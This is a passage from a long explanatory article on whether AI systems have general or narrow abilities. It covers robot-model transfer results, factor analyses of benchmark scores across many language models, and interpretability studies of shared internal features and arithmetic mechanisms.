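Deleting the air-fryer recordings, retraining the network and repeating the test would do much to settle the dispute. When O'Neill and colleagues retrained an earlier robot model without the data from another arm, it became much worse at tasks learned from that data. In the closest experiment on π0.7, Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of robot data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random 20%, then tested both on some of the short unfamiliar jobs. The first did much worse, although both had the same amount of data. Variety therefore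 helped with new jobs, but it may have done so either by building general ability or by making it more likely that the training data included a close match.

### An hour of practice, or one demonstration

Another robotics company, Generalist AI, has made bolder claims about how quickly its models learn. All the figures here come from the company, which also chose the tasks.

Generalist AI announced GEN-1, the successor to its GEN-0 model, in April 2026. The company first trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of data from people wearing recording devices during everyday activities, with no robot data. It then trained the model on about an hour of robot data for each task.

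| Task | GEN-0 design, no earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns show that earlier training raised the average by 45 percentage points, so what the model learned from human hands clearly transferred to robot grippers. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new software for running the model. Generalist AI acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

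GEN-1.5 followed in August. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes showing the model a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and having it do the task immediately, with no change to its weights. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second memory, much as a worked example goes into a language model's prompt. Reed and colleagues had wanted to do this with Gato, but its memory was too short.

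The average success rate over ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, was 59%. It rose to 83% after ten small adjustments to the model's weights, based on five minutes of recordings per task. Generalist AI says that skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning.

A useful control would be to put the robot in the same scenes without a demonstration. A model with enough experience of wallets might take out the money anyway, in which case the demonstration would have taught it little. The ten adjustments changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and the company itself compares such training to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. On Chollet's formula, the model would score much higher for needing only a few seconds of new experience, but lower if it already had most of the solution.

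The team lightly fine-tuned GEN-1.5 to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave it a dustpan instead. Surprisingly, the model used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The team searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes in the earlier training data for a precedent, but the closest matches bore little resemblance to the task. A search of descriptions can still miss a relevant clip, for the same reason that Physical Intelligence had trouble tracing air fryers in its training data.

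Parada writes that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, the small model Google released in July, can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The new robot may have a different shape, sensors and joints. She gives no success rates. Google's model needed examples from a wholly new robot, whereas π0.7 folded shirts on a robot for which it had data from other jobs but no folding examples.

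### Changing the objects, the positions and the words

Generalist AI offered GEN-1 to early-access partners, and Google did the same with its Gemini Robotics 2 action models. Independent tests therefore tend to cover older models with public weights.

These tests show that a high score can be misleading. The best models now succeed in more than 98% of attempts on LIBERO, the set of simulated jobs that Choi and colleagues used to test their game-trained model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists two follow-ups, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, which test whether models still score as well when things like the objects, their positions or the wording of the instruction change. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues write in *MESA* (2026) that all current models have a success rate near zero on follow-ups of this kind.

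We would expect a collection of narrow competences to show this fall from 98% to almost nothing. But the follow-ups keep LIBERO's original training recordings, which Wilcox and colleagues consider easy to overfit, meaning that a model can do well by memorising them. Fine-tuning on such recordings could make even a flexible model behave narrowly.

MESA, their own test, uses more varied training data and changes one thing at a time. The team fine-tuned several models on 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 one-arm tasks and 6,833 demonstrations of 57 two-arm tasks. Every scene contains extra objects that would allow other tasks, so a robot needs the instruction to know what to do. The strongest fine-tuned model was π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. The team also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general model from OpenAI, with no training on the tasks. It controlled two arms by calling software tools that moved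 the grippers.

| What the test changes | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the layout and the extra objects | 62.8% | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| Position of the objects | 68.6% | 70.5% | 41.8% |
| New objects of a known kind | 55.4% | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| New combinations of known steps | 46.7% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| New kinds of object | 26.4% | 18.6% | 52.4% |
| Average | 52.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |

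On matched tasks, the fine-tuned models generally did worse when the objects were moved. π0.5 appears to do better with moved objects only because that part of the test has a different selection of tasks.

The general model, GPT-6.1-Sol, serves as a rough control because it had practised none of the tasks, so the objects that were new to π0.5 were no less familiar to it than the others. Its score did not fall on tasks with those objects, which suggests that the tasks are not harder in themselves and that π0.5 did badly because its fine-tuning had not included the objects. The comparison is inexact because the mix of tasks varies between rows, and GPT-6.1-Sol was much better at picking things up and putting them down (64.1%) than at handling hinged or sliding parts (13.1%). It also had only 10 attempts per task, against 50 for the others.

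Wilcox and colleagues also measured whether failures came from misunderstanding the instruction. Their language-following rate is

$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}$$

When π0.5 used one arm on its training tasks, 87.6% of the tasks it completed were the ones requested. With new kinds of object, that share fell to 44.1%. It completed the requested task in 26.4% of attempts with these objects, which implies that it completed a different task in about a third of them. So it could often still move competently but had chosen the wrong object.

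This is a little odd, because π0.5 also started from a vision-language model that had learned about a huge range of objects. That knowledge may have been lost in training, or it may not have affected how the robot moved. The general model, by contrast, identified new objects well enough but handled them clumsily.

MESA also gives mixed evidence on whether training on many robots transfers. π0, an older model from the same line, had learned from a large collection of robot recordings. Wilcox and colleagues compared it with a model of the same design that had no such training. With one arm, this training raised the average from 22.8% to 31.7%. With two arms, it made no clear difference (29.6% against 30.4%), even though the collection included similar two-armed robots.

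All of this took place in simulation. The ranking of models broadly agrees with that of RoboArena, which compares robot models in trials on real arms at several laboratories, but the percentages might differ on real robots. The percentages also don't apply to π0.7, which has more varied data and richer prompts than π0.5. A test like MESA would be especially useful for π0.7, because the test's designers can at least say which combinations were missing from the fine-tuning data.

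### Reliability with and without tuning

In an earlier post on reinforcement learning, Physical Intelligence observed that getting a vision-language-action model to do a task some of the time is fairly easy, and that getting it to do so reliably is hard. The 2026 results follow this pattern:

| Model | Preparation for the particular task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, familiar tasks | None beyond general training | Often above 90% |
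| π0.7, new tasks or new pairings of task and robot | None beyond general training | 60% to 80% |
| GEN-1.5, ten simple tasks | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| GEN-1.5, the same ten tasks | Five minutes of recordings | 83% |
| GEN-1, selected tasks | About an hour of robot data | 99% |

The companies chose different tasks and scored their own results, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. Within each company's results, however, more preparation was associated with higher reliability. A factory may be able to use a robot that is 99% reliable but not one that is 70% reliable, even if the less reliable robot is more general.

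The size of the drop on unfamiliar tasks is also evidence about generality. π0.7 scored above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones, a gradual decline that a fairly general system should show. On MESA, π0.5's performance fell much further with new kinds of object, and that of models tuned on LIBERO's recordings collapsed. One plausible reason is that some models had much more varied training data than others, but the tests also differ in how far they depart from that data, and π0.7's smaller decline was measured by the company that made it.

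Fine-tuning may also make a model less flexible. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 improvised more when the team had fine-tuned it less. After a single adjustment, for example, it could remove a sheet of paper covering the bowl, although none of the recordings for that task showed this. The company suspects that a lightly tuned model can draw on more of what it learned earlier. The trade-off may be avoidable, since π0.7 matched tuned specialists on their own jobs without separate tuning, but so far it has done so only on jobs in its training data.

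## Do scores rise together? Statistics across many models

Researchers tested π0.7, SIMA 2 and most other robot and game models one at a time. Another approach is to compare the scores of dozens or hundreds of models on the same tests and see whether the ones that do well at mathematics also do well at history and programming. Language models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, and in most studies a single general factor accounts for at least half of the variation in their scores. This pattern may reflect a general ability, but it can also arise without one.

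### A general factor from three tests

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise in exact proportion and 0 if there is no such tendency. Suppose many models take tests in mathematics, history and programming, and the scores on each pair of tests have a correlation of 0.7.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among the models. This sum is the first component. If we rescale each test to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. The tests are equally correlated, so the best sum weights them equally. Its variance is 1, for a test's correlation with itself, plus 0.7 for each of the other two tests. The first component's share of the total is therefore

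$$\frac{1 + 2 \times 0.7}{3} = 0.8$$

The remaining 20% divides equally between two smaller components. If the tests were unrelated, each of the three components would have a third. In general, p tests that all correlate at r give a first component with a share of

$$\frac{1 + (p-1)\,r}{p}$$

Factor analysis is a similar method that allows for influences peculiar to each test. It treats a model's scores as

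$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is the list of scores, f is the model's level on a few hidden factors, and e is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. L holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. In the example, one factor with a loading of about 0.84 on every test explains all the correlations, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. That factor accounts for 70% of the variance, whereas the first component accounted for 80%, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often repeat the calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors larger than chance would produce.

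### Factor studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that three factors best described their data. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with next-word prediction, so the factors were only partly separate. The statistical fit was poor because the study included only 29 models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced nearly the same three groups of tasks.

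In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample and found a strong general factor. Their test scores correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human mental abilities. They had also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, which combined reading and factual knowledge. Their final analysis used a bifactor model, which divides the variation in scores between a general factor and more specific ones, and assumes that these factors are unrelated (*AI Cartography*, 2026).

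Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. Chollet's objection to measuring intelligence by skill applies here, because a factor computed only from test scores does not measure how much training those scores required.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used components mainly for prediction. The first component was close to an average of all the tests. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. The team used these components and the results of weaker models to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, taking a series of actions to finish a job. The components therefore captured something that carried over to tests outside the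 original set.

Studies from 2026 mostly agree that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in scores on ten widely used benchmarks and interpreted this partly as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, and up to two more that were larger than chance would produce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between every pair of eight benchmarks, averaging 0.82. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a general factor in tests of creativity.

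| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors: 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor: 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | First component: nearly 80%; first three: about 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor: 75% |
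| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | First component: 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | One factor: 81.5% |

The creativity factor still had 76.8% of its variance after the researchers removed the influence of reasoning ability. Either creativity tests share something besides reasoning, or the reasoning score was an imperfect measure of whatever raises all the scores.

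After removing the general component from models' scores, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that what was left of the scores on grade-school mathematics and difficult science questions correlated at −0.80. Some negative correlations are inevitable after removing a weighted average, because the remainders balance out, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. The −0.80 may therefore not reflect a trade-off between two kinds of ability.

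### Epoch AI's index and the Claude component

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, turns many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty should get 73% when α is 1 and 88% when α is 2.

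A computer program adjusts the values of C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models and benchmarks link them. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (2025) has 150.

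The index can't prove that models have one general capability, because its formula assumes they do. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. How closely the formula fits the scores is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. But some of the errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

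Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern using principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance in scores and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second was barely larger than expected by chance. It had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or completes office work, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

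The analysis is from late 2025, and newer models may split into different groups. It also filled in missing scores using the most similar benchmarks or models, which could make the shared pattern look stronger than it is. Still, the second component matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming agents. This match suggests that training a model heavily for one kind of work doesn't necessarily make it exceptional at another.

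Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world.

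### Three ways to get a correlation of 0.7

The switch with 600 specialists belongs to the contingent world. If many builders make such switches, differences in their budgets are enough to make the scores rise together. Suppose 70% of the variation in each specialist's score comes from the budget and 30% from luck. Any two specialists' scores will then correlate at 0.7 across the switches, and the first principal component of three tests will account for 80% of the variance.

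A second explanation comes from a dispute about human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people's scores on different tests rise together because of a general mental ability. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that many small, independent abilities could produce the same correlations if each test drew on a large number of them and different tests shared some.

The argument is easy to check with numbers. Imagine 1,000 independent abilities that vary equally from one model to another. Each test draws on 700 of them at random, and the score is their sum. Two tests will have about 490 abilities in common, because 70% of the 700 in one test will also be in the other. The correlation between the tests is the number they share divided by the number each uses:

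$$\frac{490}{700} = 0.7$$

Three such tests again give a first component with 80% of the variance. A single general ability that accounted for 70% of the variance in each score would give the same result. Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it can't distinguish between the three explanations.

Each of Thomson's small abilities is useful in most of the tests, so they aren't what this debate means by narrow competences. A model that had them could probably do well on a new test that needed the same ones. It would fail on tasks that required abilities it lacked, and the correlations don't show which tasks those are. Some of the overlap between tests may also be trivial. For example, a history question and a chemistry question both require a model to read English and choose one of four answers.

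### How much of the factor comes from scale?

There is good evidence that the amount of training explains part of the general factor. In each model family that Ruan and colleagues examined, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. When a small and a large model are made from the same recipe, the large one usually has more capacity for every subject.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) tried to remove the effect of model size by subtracting the score that a model's number of weights would predict. This lowered the average correlation between 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If every pair of tasks had the average correlation, the first component's share of the variance would fall from about 66% to 51%. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but the remaining correlations are about as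 strong as those between human mental tests.

But the number of weights is an imperfect measure of a developer's effort. Two models with seven billion weights may have learned from very different amounts of text, and one may have had far more training afterward. Kearns's correction doesn't account for those differences, so some of the remaining 0.48 could still come from differences in budget.

Kearns also argues that an ordinary factor analysis produces a dominant factor that is mostly a stand-in for model size. In his ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, while his own analysis, which adjusts for size, found two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But another version, which left size out and only replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, gave 41% and 37%. The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have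 split the dominant factor, so the number of factors can depend on a fairly technical choice.

Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models the same way, so comparisons over such a long period tend to give high correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the steady trend over time from its scores and still found positive correlations between all the benchmarks. In that small sample, at least, newer models beating older ones doesn't fully explain the general factor.

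### The choice of tests and models

A general factor can only be as broad as the tests used to derive it. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from one collection of exam questions, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow selection may have strengthened the factor. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index built by Ho and colleagues, who note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

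A dominant factor can even hide a complete lack of connection. Suppose an analysis has 30 language tests that correlate at 0.7 and one robot test that is unrelated to any of them. The first component still has

$$\frac{1 + 29 \times 0.7}{31} = 0.69$$

or 69% of the total variance. A summary might report that one general factor explains most of the differences across 31 tests, although it explains nothing about the robot.

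Across the benchmarks Epoch AI compared, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for tests of the same type and 0.68 for tests of different types, such as mathematics and programming. The small gap supports the idea of a general ability within this range of tests. It also means a high mathematics score is only slightly better evidence of mathematical skill than of good overall performance.

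The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. Standard statistical methods treat each model as an independent case, but many models are fine-tuned copies of the same base. A sample might contain 100 copies of a strong base model and 100 copies of a weak one. If the strong base is better at every subject, scores on all the tests will be highly correlated, but the correlation will reflect one difference between two base models rather than a pattern across 200 independent ones.

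In Burnell and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Ilić and Gignac cut an initial list of 3,862 models to 591 to avoid duplicates, and larger versions of their sample gave very similar results. But they identified duplicates partly by comparing names and scores, so models built on the same base under different names could remain.

Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the usual statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the kinds of model available change quickly. So a factor found in one year's models may not apply to the next year's.

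### Between models and inside one

Even a perfect sample would show how models differ from each other, not how any one of them works. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and headlights, so a survey of cars would find a general quality factor, even though a car's seats don't help its brakes. Factor analysis also can't detect a skill that all the models have to the same degree, because only differences affect the results.

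A better way to study one model is to change it and see which scores rise or fall. Burnell and colleagues' data allows roughly this comparison, because it includes small GPT-3 models from OpenAI and InstructGPT models of the same size that were trained further to follow instructions. In the scores below, 0 is the sample average.

| Model | Comprehension | Reasoning | Next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
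| GPT-3 ada | −2.22 | −0.57 | −0.51 |
| InstructGPT ada | −2.02 | −0.54 | −4.00 |
| GPT-3 curie | −0.34 | −0.44 | 0.10 |
| InstructGPT curie | −0.19 | −0.49 | −0.99 |

In both pairs, the model trained to follow instructions was much worse at next-word prediction but about the same at comprehension and reasoning, so these abilities can change separately even though they correlate across the whole sample. Training to answer questions deliberately moves a model away from merely continuing text, which makes the result less surprising. The models in both pairs are also small and old. Still, the comparison shows why a developer can't infer from a correlation between two abilities across models whether improving one will improve the other.

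### Language, games and robots

Correlations between language tests can't show whether the general factor extends to very different kinds of work. Epoch AI's study of components covers the widest range of tasks among the analyses described here. Its benchmarks include Balrog, a collection of games, and the Factorio Learning Environment, based on a game about building factories. Balrog had a weight of 0.27 in the general component, close to the 0.30 for a set of difficult science questions. The Factorio test was instead prominent in the Claude component. Game playing therefore seems to be related partly to general performance and partly to skill at working as an agent.

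None of the heavily weighted benchmarks in that study involves a robot, and the other studies concentrate on language models. Without robot scores for the same models, we can't tell whether the general factor includes physical control or covers only work with text and screens. Language and robotics could have separate, uncorrelated general factors.

It would be hard to collect the missing scores fairly. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 produces no text, so it can't take a history exam. Scoring it zero would make language and robot skills look opposed, and leaving the score blank would remove the comparison. Epoch AI's index has a milder form of this problem, as Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low rating even if it is excellent in its own field. Testing models that can attempt both kinds of work could avoid this problem. Wilcox and colleagues have already had GPT-6.1-Sol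 control simulated robot arms through software tools, and a few dozen other general models could take the same test.

### Scales based on what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues start from the tasks instead of the differences between models. They describe 18 rubrics for judging how much a test item demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same approach, the language model GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on each rubric.

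A question about how long a ball takes to fall might require level 3 in quantitative reasoning, level 2 in natural science and level 0 in social science. Suppose a model usually answers items correctly up to level 4 in quantitative reasoning but only up to level 1 in natural science. We would expect it to get this question wrong because it doesn't know enough physics, even though it can do the arithmetic. We couldn't explain this failure from an average benchmark score, which is also a poor guide to success on a single item.

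Zhou and colleagues rate the items on each scale, work out a model's ability level on that scale from the items it gets right and wrong, and then train a separate program to predict the model's success on new items from their ratings. They report that the program predicts results on individual items well, including items from tasks and benchmarks it had not seen.

These ability levels don't depend on which other models are in the sample. Adding 100 copies of a weak model would change the result of a factor analysis but leave every other model's levels the same. The ratings also show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests or, for example, whether the items in a "reasoning" test mostly demand knowledge.

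The scales could also help distinguish a general system from the switch with 600 specialists. The switch's success depends more on whether a task is on its list than on how demanding the task is, so predictions based on demands would work badly for it. When such predictions work well for a model on benchmarks new to the program that makes them, the model's abilities must apply across many tasks. However, the model itself may have trained on similar items.

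The ratings also come from a language model that follows rubrics written by people, so the scales may miss things that are hard for AI but not for humans. The dimensions listed in *Scales++* include spatial reasoning and navigation but nothing like grip or reaction time, which a robot would need to catch a falling cup.

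## Shared or separate machinery inside the networks

Test scores measure only a network's answers. To find out whether the network uses the same parts for different tasks, researchers record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see how the answer changes.

### How to find a shared part

The smallest unit researchers usually examine is a neuron, which holds one of those numbers. A single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a second network to translate the activity into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to stand for one thing, such as Texas or a rhyme. The search for shared features has four steps:

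1. Run the model on several tasks and record which features are active.
2. Choose a feature that is active in more than one task.
3. Remove it, or replace it with another, and run the tasks again.
4. See which answers change.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. Before it answered, features representing Texas were active, although the question didn't mention Texas. When the team replaced them with California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

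The first two steps alone can't prove that tasks share machinery. A feature may be active in two tasks just because both are in English, or because the network computes it in both but uses it in only one. Changing the feature is a causal test, but it can also mislead. When researchers remove a feature, another part of the network may take over, so the answer can stay the same even if the network had been using that feature. Researchers may also need to push a feature far beyond its normal strength, which puts the network in a state it would never reach on its own.

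### One idea in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They selected 27 features that seemed to work across languages, and 20 of these were active in all three versions. Only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in the team's simplified diagrams for all three, so counting active features alone would have overstated how much the three versions shared.

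The team then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- **The operation.** They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used.
- **The word.** They replaced the features for smallness with English-derived features for heat, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
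- **The language.** They replaced the features that track the language of the text, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

These results are hard to explain if the model has separate systems for French and Chinese. However, the first change began to work only at about four times the features' normal strength, and the team used six times the normal strength.

To see how common such sharing is, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and compared the features that were active in each version:

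$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{features active in both versions}}{\text{features active in at least one}}$$

If 100 features are active in English, 100 in French, and 50 of them are the same, the overlap is 50 of 150 distinct features, or 33%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap was high in the middle layers and low in the first and last ones, where the network reads and produces particular words. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which share no alphabet. Anthropic reports that Haiku's share of common features is more than twice the smaller model's. This part of the study measured only which features were active, and two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

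English still has a special role in Haiku, where the shared features for "large" connect more directly to the English word than to the French or Chinese one. All these findings come from cases where the method worked, and it gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other neurons are specific to one language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found small groups of them in open models such as LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, mostly in the first and last layers. Switching off one language's neurons damaged the model's output in that language much more than in others, which is causal evidence for separate parts. The neurons' location also fits the pattern in Haiku, where the languages share most in the middle layers. A network with this structure can reuse an idea across languages, but the languages can still interfere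 with each other during training.

### A common store of words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether a model has a general store that many different processes can read from. Such a store would be broader than a feature shared by a few tasks. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to all its specialised processes at once. The team takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

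Their method finds internal activity that a model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here h with the subscripts ℓ and t is the network's list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t in the text. The h on top is the corresponding list in the last layer, at the same position or a later one, from which the network chooses its next word. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. The average E runs over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. The team uses J to find a direction in the network's activity for each word in the network's vocabulary. More activity in that direction makes the network more likely to produce the word, now or later. The team calls the combinations of a few such directions the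 J-space.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-space contains "spider", though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

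If many processes share the store, the same replacement should work for all of them. The team replaced "France" with "China" in the store while the model handled prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. It failed most often where the original word was only weakly present, so the model may have kept those concepts in a form that the method can't read.

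The clearest result on shared and separate machinery came from a passage in Spanish. The team exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space and gave the model several tasks:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
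| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether a version with an added French sentence switches language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was much the same across eight passages. The model can write Spanish without "Spanish" in the J-space, presumably by using other information about the language that the exchange left untouched. But "Spanish" was present there about equally often in all the tasks, so measuring activity alone would have suggested that the model used it in every task.

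The team also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position in the text and tested the model on 14 tasks. The model did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive and finding an answer in a passage. Its performance on translation, summarising, sonnets and two-step questions fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less when it could write out its working, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

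Sonnet 4.5 has a common store that it needs for combining information, but it does much of its routine work elsewhere. The store holds about 25 words at a time and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. Gurnee and colleagues found no evidence that the processing outside the store divides into self-contained modules, so it would be a mistake to describe that processing as a collection of specialized parts.

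Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the results for general readers. The company also published reviews by outside experts, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, point out that the J-space shares all its neurons with routine processing.

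Another reviewer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. Swapping an English word in the middle layers changed answers in other languages, as it did in Claude. Swapping the word the model was about to report had a weak effect. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be because Qwen is a weaker model or because his team made mistakes in its version. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so those results don't show that Qwen went through the middle step at all. Nanda is convinced that models have some working memory of this kind, but he is less sure of its detailed properties and of whether they are the same in every model.

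The method is also biased, because it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. It would miss "prompt injection", for example, which takes two tokens.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A person who learns column addition can add any two numbers with one procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found no single procedure like this in four open language models, three with 6 to 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion.

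The researchers ran the model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =", then replaced one component's output with its output from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed a lot, the component mattered. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the components found this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

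Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others were active when a number was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule is enough to produce the answer, but several of them each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the rule applied to, and had less effect on other problems.

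About 45% of the neurons important to each operation were unique to it, so addition and division share some of their machinery but not all of it. The rules also built up gradually in the one model whose training the team could follow, which doesn't look like a single skill arriving all at once. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they defined the types of rule themselves and may have imposed human categories on the network. Their models also read a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit.

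*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more orderly mechanism in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers along a helix, or coil, and add two numbers by combining their positions on it, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. Interventions on the models showed that the helix matters for addition and subtraction, and to some extent for multiplication and division. This account may be partly compatible with that of Nikankin and colleagues, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to a position on the helix. They had argued that regular patterns of this sort were only one part of a larger collection of rules.

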